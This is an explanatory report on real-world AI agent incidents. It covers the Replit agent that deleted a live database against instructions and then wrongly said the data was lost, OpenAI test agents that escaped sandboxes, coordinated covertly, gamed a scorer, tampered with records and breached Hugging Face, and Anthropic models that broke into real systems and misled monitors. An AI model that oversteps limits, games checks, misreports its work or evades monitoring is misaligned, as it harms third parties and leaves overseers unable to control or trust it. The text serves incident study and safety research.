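In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which hosts such projects. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote that the data was lost for good, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

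The database checked the agent's credentials, which allowed the deletion, but it had no way to check Lemkin's instruction, which was only text in the model's input. It would have accepted the same command if an attacker had caused it through a prompt injection in a file the agent was reading. That month, someone slipped a prompt into Amazon's Q extension in an attempt to do much the same damage.

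The accident shows only part of the harm that such permissions allow. Deleting a database is easy to notice, and a backup can repair it. An attacker may prefer to use the same credentials to copy the records quietly, which no backup can undo. If builders respond to an accidental deletion by blocking deletions, an attacker can still copy the records, which is the more likely goal.

To find excessive permissions, a reviewer lists everything the agent's credentials allow and compares the list with what the agent needed over a period such as a month. The hospital's assistant needs to read only the record of the patient in the letter, but its account may be able to read every record. The reviewer then logs in to a copy of the system with the agent's credentials and tries the unnecessary actions without the model. If the system allows them, the only protection is the model's behaviour.

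### Strong Go programs with a blind spot

The board game Go shows how much more harm a system's faults can cause when there is an attacker. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program purely to beat KataGo. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it was weak enough for human amateurs to beat easily.

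The attacking program got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it could no longer be saved. A strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play. Good players rarely create such rings, so KataGo's training probably included few of them. Their rarity also means that the fault has almost no effect in ordinary games and would barely change a rating based on them.

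In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), some of the same researchers tested three defences, including repeated training against the attacks. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won. A useful test therefore trains a new attacker after each fix instead of replaying the old games. These attackers could practise against KataGo itself without limit, which is harder to do when a company monitors and charges for use of its model.

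### Are these just ordinary software flaws?

One can object that calling these faults safety problems adds nothing. Security engineers have recommended giving programs only the permissions they need since the 1970s, and people wrote insecure code long before AI did. Gao and colleagues explain that in traditional safety engineering, safety means freedom from unacceptable risks of injury, property loss or environmental damage. By that definition, a package that fails to install is hardly a safety failure.

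The objection is mostly right about excessive permissions. Separating the databases would also have protected Lemkin's data from a careless employee or a faulty script. The objection is partly right about insecure code. Wu and colleagues built their tasks from vulnerabilities found in real software, so their results can't show that agents write worse code than people do.

The objection is weaker for faults that come from training, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. An engineer can't directly edit how KataGo's network evaluates rings of stones, or delete a chatbot's tendency to agree with users. Even if one developer stops its model from inventing package names, other companies' models can go on producing the same names.

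A model's refusals can prevent accidents even if jailbreaks can defeat them. Gao and colleagues cite a view that is therefore too strict, that a safety mechanism is functionally safe only if its designers built it to resist malicious people.

For each fault, it is more useful to ask whether the fix for the accident also stops the attack. An error message is enough when a package doesn't exist, but no error appears once an attacker has registered the name. Backups would have restored Lemkin's data, but they don't help someone whose records an attacker has copied. According to Tukur and colleagues, most research on shortcuts in AI engineering treats the safety and security effects of those shortcuts separately. If a hospital divides its bug reports the same way, its security staff might never hear about the empty allergy list.

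## When flawed training makes the AI system the intruder: the Hugging Face breach

A fault in a model can cause a break-in even when nobody outside exploits it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to, and no outsider had tampered with them. Their training had rewarded the habits that led to the attack, and weak containment let them carry it out.

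### Measured score and intended value

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure without achieving the task's purpose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from a decade earlier, in which a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

Let $V(a)$ be how far an action $a$ achieves what the builders want, and let $R(a)$ be the score it earns. Then

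$$R(a) = V(a) + G(a)$$

where $G(a)$ is the gap between the two. Reinforcement learning makes actions with a high $R$ more likely, whether the score comes from $V$ or from $G$.

Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and scores 1 if the program passes its automated tests and 0 if it fails. An honest repair works 30% of the time, so its expected score and expected value are both 0.3. The agent could instead try to rewrite the tests so that any program passes, which works 90% of the time. Rewriting the tests scores 0.9 on average but has no value to the builders, so the whole 0.9 is $G$. Training on this score will favour rewriting the tests.

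If honest work succeeds with probability $p$ and cheating with probability $q$, cheating has the higher expected score whenever $q > p$. On an impossible task, $p$ is zero, so even a cheat that works one time in a thousand has a higher expected score. That is also higher than the score for admitting that the task is impossible, unless the scorer gives credit for that. The score may also leave out harm to other people, so $R$ can be 1 for a break-in at another company even though $V$ is well below zero.

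### Habits learned in training

Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size that the company sells. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI says it had trained the research model to persist with long tasks and to work with other agents, among other abilities.

Some of the training tasks were broken. One agent had to set a post on a local website to a particular time, but the page had no option for this. The agent searched its surroundings, took full control of the machine and changed the time that way. Another agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to access the hidden original and copied the original instead. Both agents received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

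OpenAI later searched its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. It found that agents had probed their surroundings in this way increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the research model. We would expect this increase if the rewards were reinforcing the habit. The report doesn't describe a comparison run without those rewards, which would make the evidence stronger.

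Training for teamwork also seems to have led some agents to communicate without authorisation. OpenAI gives some agents a tool for sharing work, but in rare cases agents without it left notes for each other in shared storage. OpenAI believes they were generalising from tasks where cooperation had helped. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

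### The test and the shared package store

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks, built from real vulnerabilities in popular software, in which an agent has to turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving secret data, called a flag, from the target program. The instructions allowed the agent to use only the vulnerability named in the task.

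Some of the tasks may have no solution, because the named vulnerability isn't enough to reach the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This is probably partly because agents stuck on a task kept working, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to discover the other agents' messages.

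To measure its models' maximum ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and used lighter standing instructions than its products have. This was a reasonable way to test them, but it left the agents' isolation as the main barrier between them and the outside world.

The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. But many needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared package store running a program called Artifactory. The store connected the sandboxes to each other, because agents could leave text there for others to read, and to the internet, because it could download packages. When agents found flaws that let them make the store send requests for them, it became a confused deputy, like the assistant that fetched a patient's record for an attacker. A table like the hospital's,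 listing who could write to and read each part of the system, would have shown the connection between sandboxes before any agent found it.

### Warnings, breach and discovery

OpenAI had several warnings before the breach, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* emphasised. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
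|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note in the store asking others for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Agents used a flaw in the store to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the store, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
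| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic made the store crash, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the store, blocked the known flaw and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice the breach |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
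| 19 July | An alarm reported unusual use of the store's credentials | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved | It told Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st |

The crucial mistake was to treat the events of early July as an ordinary security problem. Staff fixed the vulnerability they had found and rebuilt the store, which also deleted the agents' messages. But the research model had been in training while the message board existed, and anything it had learned from the board was still in its weights. Agents regained internet access within 47 hours of the new store coming online. The leaders handling the July response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although other staff had seen the messages in May and June.

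### From a message board to Hugging Face

OpenAI asked two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for help in the rebuilt store. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board to send over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined in.

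One agent searched for logins to Hugging Face, where the group hoped to find useful data about the test. On 10 July, it found 14 logins that users had accidentally exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded harmful datasets that made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose its credentials and later run the agents' commands. About 700 agents took part in the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one worker, a program that processes datasets, to having administrative access across several clusters of machines.

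The agents ran commands on 41 workers and gained full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal network and messaging service. They also copied some private data into public datasets, where strangers could have found it.

The breach could have done much more harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Had the agents changed a popular model, they could have harmed everyone who downloaded it, as an attacker can by poisoning a shared file. One agent did alter a private code repository and propose the change for inclusion, but nobody accepted it. Luck may have helped limit the damage. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time,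 and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI. It then tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' providers blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own computers. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. The agents responsible for the intrusion were running with the same kinds of filters switched off.

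### Security holes the agents left behind

The agents also opened new routes into OpenAI. From 9 July, some of them worked on replacing a trusted software image (a ready-made copy of a program and everything it needs to run) in the package store with one of their own. They succeeded in making the swap, which they intended to get their target in the test to load the substitute and let them finish their task. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substitute. If one had, the agents' code would have started automatically under a trusted name, which is what an outside attacker tries to achieve by tampering with a supplier's files.

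On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that the earlier agents had left where anyone connected to the store could read them. They used the keys to make themselves administrators, as the earlier agents had, without repeating the work. An outsider who had reached the store could have done the same.

Agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets that day, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. They created entry points that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to internet traffic. These actions did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack, but they set off the alarm that led OpenAI to discover it.

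### What the agents were after

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. In the outside inquiry, METR and Redwood say that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. But after reading the published ExploitGym paper, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and to fail them for using the wrong method.

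OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check. An agent could have passed by submitting its flag, so the attack gained the agents nothing. They were pursuing their own estimate of $R$, which was wrong. Fixing the real scorer would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because the agents had never seen that scorer.

To examine motives, METR and Redwood had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. About 60% were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The categories also overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had judged it.

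The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because OpenAI's shorter summary, published the same day, also says that many agents carried on because they thought a correct flag was not enough. The difference still matters for prevention, since keeping answers off public websites would hinder an agent looking for answers but not these agents, which already had them.

A wish to maximise their own scores doesn't explain everything the agents did, either. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the others. Many of these volunteers had concluded that they would fail anyway, which makes their choice less puzzling. But agents also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and in their reasoning they often mentioned helping "peers" or "the collective". This fits OpenAI's explanation that the agents carried over habits from teamwork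 training.

Messages from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. In one case, an agent paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. The same weakness makes prompt injection possible, and anyone else who could write to the board might have directed the group this way.

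### What each inquiry could check

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August, including training and the response | Mostly 7–13 July |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems, training records and staff | About 1,300 records of agents' work and a copy of the main message board |
| Not covered | The exact prompt given to the agents | The origins of the behaviour in training, the safeguards, and the attack on OpenAI itself |

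OpenAI's report covers far more, but the company was investigating its own conduct. It brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see the report before publication or try to confirm its claims, so the account of how training encouraged the attack relies on OpenAI's own reporting.

The outside inquiry was more independent but narrower. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers say they noted any omission that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000.

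The researchers needed AI models to read the records because many ran to millions of tokens each. Most of the reading fell to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers caught it making mistakes and siding with the agents too readily, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of messages and participants come from logs and are fairly reliable. Their findings about what the agents thought depend more on the model's judgement, and the agents' written reasoning may not show everything that influenced them.

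### Whether the agents did what they were asked

In the first days after the disclosure, people disagreed about what kind of failure this was. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that the agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Woodward thought it had cheated to reach its goal. On this view, the people who set a hacking task and let the agent reach a live system made the mistake.

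Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. Later evidence supports him. Agents had instructions to use only the vulnerability in the task, and METR found that they often recognised Hugging Face as out of bounds. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, so the instructions were clear enough for at least some to follow. No agent in the records tried to alert a human.

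The view that the agents were gaming the scorer explains this better, because it doesn't require them to have misunderstood anything. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, goes further and argues that training models to complete tasks gives them goals based on success, including gaining abilities that help them succeed in general. OpenAI's training records are consistent with that, and so is the agents' interest in credentials with no obvious use for their tasks. But the records don't show whether the agents had a lasting goal of this kind or only habits that difficult tasks brought out.

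Gaming a scorer also differs from what researchers call scheming, which is secretly working towards some other goal. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) in July that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead users. The outside inquiry later found that some agents had tampered with records of their actions, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people. This makes the agents look more deceptive than they did in July, though still not clearly hostile to the people running the test.

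Others put most of the blame on containment. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of Abundant Security, called the testing itself "totally normal" but told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should have found a way to cut the test environment off from the outside world. Stephen Casper, a public policy researcher at Harvard, thought the agents had not been well isolated or well monitored. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because containing a system with no internet connection does not depend on finding every flaw in a package store. OpenAI had also known since late May that agents could get online through the package store it was using.

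Monitoring might have helped as well. OpenAI says its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would catch an unfamiliar attack.

OpenAI also tested whether its usual safeguards would have changed the agents' behaviour. With the standing instructions and surrounding software of its products, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. That is a large reduction, but it is not enough for a test on this scale. If 20,000 agents run and 3% of them would attack something outside the task, a hundredfold reduction lowers the number of attackers from 600 to six. Six could still be enough for a breach, because a single agent found the exposed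 logins and all the others got them through the message board.

Woodward's explanation has the least support of the three. The best explanation is that the agents tried to reach Hugging Face to game the scorer, and succeeded because containment was poor. OpenAI could have prevented this breach by isolating the test properly, but the model would still have had the tendencies that led to it. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into real systems during tests.

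### Reward hacking and wider misalignment

An earlier experiment suggests that learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves outside them. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those cheats. One cheat ended the test program early with a success signal, so the tests seemed to pass.

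The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also did worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning in half of the responses involved pretending to be aligned while hiding harmful aims. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well there, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

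When the researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. As with Betley and colleagues' insecure code, the wider misalignment seems to depend on both the behaviour and what it implies about the assistant.

Anthropic's researchers deliberately taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so the 12% and 50% figures don't estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong. But the results do show that developers shouldn't treat reward hacking as a problem that only spoils test scores.

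It is unknown whether OpenAI's research model had changed in this broader way. The agents cheated, broke into computers and ignored limits they had recognised, but they did all of it while working on a test that seemed impossible to pass. To find out, someone would have to compare the model before and after the training that rewarded cheating, on tasks where cheating brings no advantage. METR and Redwood could not run the model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident, and their inquiry did not cover whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

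## Finding out whether an incident was an attack, an accident or misalignment

After Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems, its researchers ran the models again in altered circumstances, which METR and Redwood could not do. The results changed the company's explanation of why the models had broken in.

The same harm can have very different causes. Suppose the hospital's assistant drafts ten times the right dose. An attacker may have put a false statement in the letter, or the software that scans letters may have lost a decimal point. Or training may have taught the model to guess a missing dose, because a complete order scored better than an incomplete one. To tell these apart, an investigator should:

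1. preserve the records
2. contain the system so that it does no more harm
3. tell the people affected, and any authority with a right to know
4. reconstruct what happened
5. work out what each explanation predicts, and test the predictions.

### What the first label decides

Somebody usually names the cause before anyone has investigated it, and that label decides who works on the problem.

| First label | Who acts | What they repair | What may remain if the label is wrong |
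|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Security staff | The attacker's way in | A model that does the same harm with no attacker |
| Accident | Engineers who run the system | The setting or program that failed | A model that misuses the next opening it finds |
| Misalignment | The people who train the model | Training tasks and rewards | An open connection that any other model or intruder can use |

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models' motives, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was only trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will look for a command the filter doesn't recognise.

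Investigators can also be too quick to suspect the model. The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour stopped once researchers made clear which instruction took priority.

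### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's four incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret data, called the flag. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the flag, and the usual filters against hacking were off.

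| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
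| Mythos 5 | A document told staff to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI | Published a malicious package under that name, then used a stolen login to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's application | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Mythos 5 exploited the same weakness as people who register package names that AI models have invented. PyPI removed its package less than an hour after publication, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them, so the package probably did less damage than it could have.

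Anthropic described the last three incidents on 30 July, before it knew about the first, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. Anthropic argued that the models had orders to attack and that the prompt had falsely told them they were offline, so they assumed whatever they found was part of the exercise.

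### Keeping the evidence and stopping the harm

Investigators should copy the records before they shut anything down, because containment can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store in early July, it also deleted the agents' messages. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full history of messages and a snapshot of the files the agent was using as the minimum for later replays. Investigators also need the same version of the model. Websites and other live services will have changed by then, so another model may have to imitate their replies.

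Records of an incident may be unreliable. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that investigators should treat an agent's transcripts and written reasoning as untrusted input, and protect the software that stores and displays them as critical infrastructure. Some agents have already weakened their own monitoring. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents during three weeks of stress-testing. Rein adds that today's models still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence.

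Monitoring can contain an incident only if someone acts on the alarm. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, when it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By then the three break-ins were over, and the earliest dated from April.

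### Who has to be told

Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't change its passwords or warn its customers until the developer contacts it.

Finding out whether an incident was an attack, an accident or misalignment can take months. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

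In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. They must tell the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and national authorities where appropriate. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
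- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which adds deadlines for the first report. These deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the incident involved | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
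| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If a developer never searches its records, the period it has for reporting an incident may therefore never begin. The developer's duty is also to inform authorities, not the organisation that was hacked. If that organisation held personal data, EU privacy law separately requires it to notify its own regulator, normally within 72 hours of learning of the breach.

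Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers break-ins during tests. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue it does not, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the hacked systems were real. But the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an exercise that was supposed to stay inside a simulation does not fit that definition well. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model already on the market.

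The Commission may soon have to take a position. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

### Searching for other cases

An investigator also has to find out whether there were other incidents. Anthropic's July review used AI agents to search 141,006 test runs, but it missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting records for METR. The set included the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January.

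Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about one in fifty. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious.

The search found the four again, so it could detect cases like them, but this doesn't show how often it would miss a different kind. A model's written reasoning can also mislead the model reviewing it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the commands and their results, it flagged about 50%.

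Outsiders can sometimes check part of such an account, because real websites keep traces. In the newsletter *Edition 14*, Hakan (2026) describes how Boyd, a member of an online group looking for signs of AI agents' activity on the web, worked out which PyPI package Mythos 5 had uploaded. Anthropic had not named the package in July.

### Replaying a record with the evidence changed

The July explanation was based largely on what the models had written while they worked. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic said in September that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

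To test the explanation, the company's researchers used a method called resampling. They stopped the record just before a harmful action, changed one piece of evidence, and let the model continue from there many times. If $h$ is the original record up to that point, $h'$ is the edited one and $a$ is the harmful action, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = P_\theta(a \mid h') - P_\theta(a \mid h)$$

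The weights $\theta$ and the rest of the record stay the same, so a large difference must come from the edit. Small differences are hard to detect. If the model takes the action about half the time and the researchers run each version 50 times, the two rates will often differ by ten percentage points by chance.

Each explanation predicts a different response to evidence. If a model attacks because it wrongly thinks its target is simulated, evidence that the target is real should reduce the attacks. If it attacks because it thinks it has permission, evidence that it has none should reduce them more. If it continues with the task regardless, neither kind of evidence should have much effect.

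| Model | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the package registry was real | Acted outside its sandbox | About 45% | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | Accessed the company's site | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner forbidding access | Accessed the company's site | 69% | 23% |
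| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | Accessed the company's site | 69% | 0% |
| Internal model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Stopped attacking within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
| Internal model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real | Stopped attacking within ten actions | 5.5% | 100% |

### Three models, three kinds of failure

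The results for Mythos 5 count heavily against the July explanation. With the added signs, it acknowledged that the registry might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went outside its sandbox as often as before. It gave up its original route only when the record included an explicit statement that the computer it was contacting was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

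As it worked, Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. When researchers paused the record shortly after it had settled on its plan and asked about this, it acknowledged the possibility up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, that had fallen almost to zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence on its own judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the original model had said this of only 1% during the incident. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers asked the copies directly and the original model had to raise the question itself.

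Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, and confirmed this 89% of the time when asked. It took the matching names, and the fact that it could reach the site from the exercise, as evidence that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. When researchers asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had. A banner forbidding access stopped most of its attacks. In nearly all the replays where it still accessed the site, it only read pages or data.

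The internal model had looked best in July, when Anthropic took some encouragement from the fact that its newest model had stopped by itself. But it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays from that point, each of which lasted up to ten actions. If every further stretch of ten actions gave it the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within 120 actions would be

$$1 - 0.945^{12} \approx 0.49$$

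If the model's decisions were closely linked, so that after continuing once it would keep continuing, the probability would stay near 5.5% however long it ran. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth. Either way, the original run was lucky, and it was a mistake to read a trend into three models with one incident each.

In its September diagnosis, Anthropic identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. A further test suggests how the two reinforce each other. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier, so a few steps of its own work were enough to weaken the effect of a clear instruction.

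It is less certain whether Mythos 5 knew what it was doing. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. At 19% of the points where Mythos 5 called the internet simulated, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences indicated that the internet was real. But the tool's output can include made-up details, and Anthropic treats it as weak evidence.

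This uncertainty makes a common definition hard to apply. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action misalignment if the model knew the action went against the user's intentions, and a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm. A model that rationalises away what the evidence shows falls between the two. For choosing a fix, the label matters less than the fact that better information alone would not reliably have stopped Mythos 5.

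There was also an operational failure. The tests were not isolated from the internet as intended, and Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if they had been. Each incident needed both the open connection and the model's willingness to continue, so a fault tree would join the two with an AND gate. The test design also gave the models little opportunity to stop. Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. When researchers gave the internal model a working way to abandon an impossible task, it abandoned the task in every replay within four turns of finding that its target had gone.

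All these figures are somewhat uncertain because the edited records still contain the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it, and because AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between two versions of a record than in any single percentage.

### Whether newer models would do the same

To compare models from a fresh start, the researchers built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

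That is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but not on every older model. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, scored 22%, and Opus 4.6 scored 21%, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a steady improvement. The newer models did better on a different test, which measured how often a model tried to escape its sandbox during ordinary programming and data work. Mythos 5 did so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

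Anthropic warns against reading the harm figures as rates for ordinary use. An automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. The newer models also did severe harm only after stating that their surroundings were fake. They were right in this test, so it can't show what they would do on the real internet.

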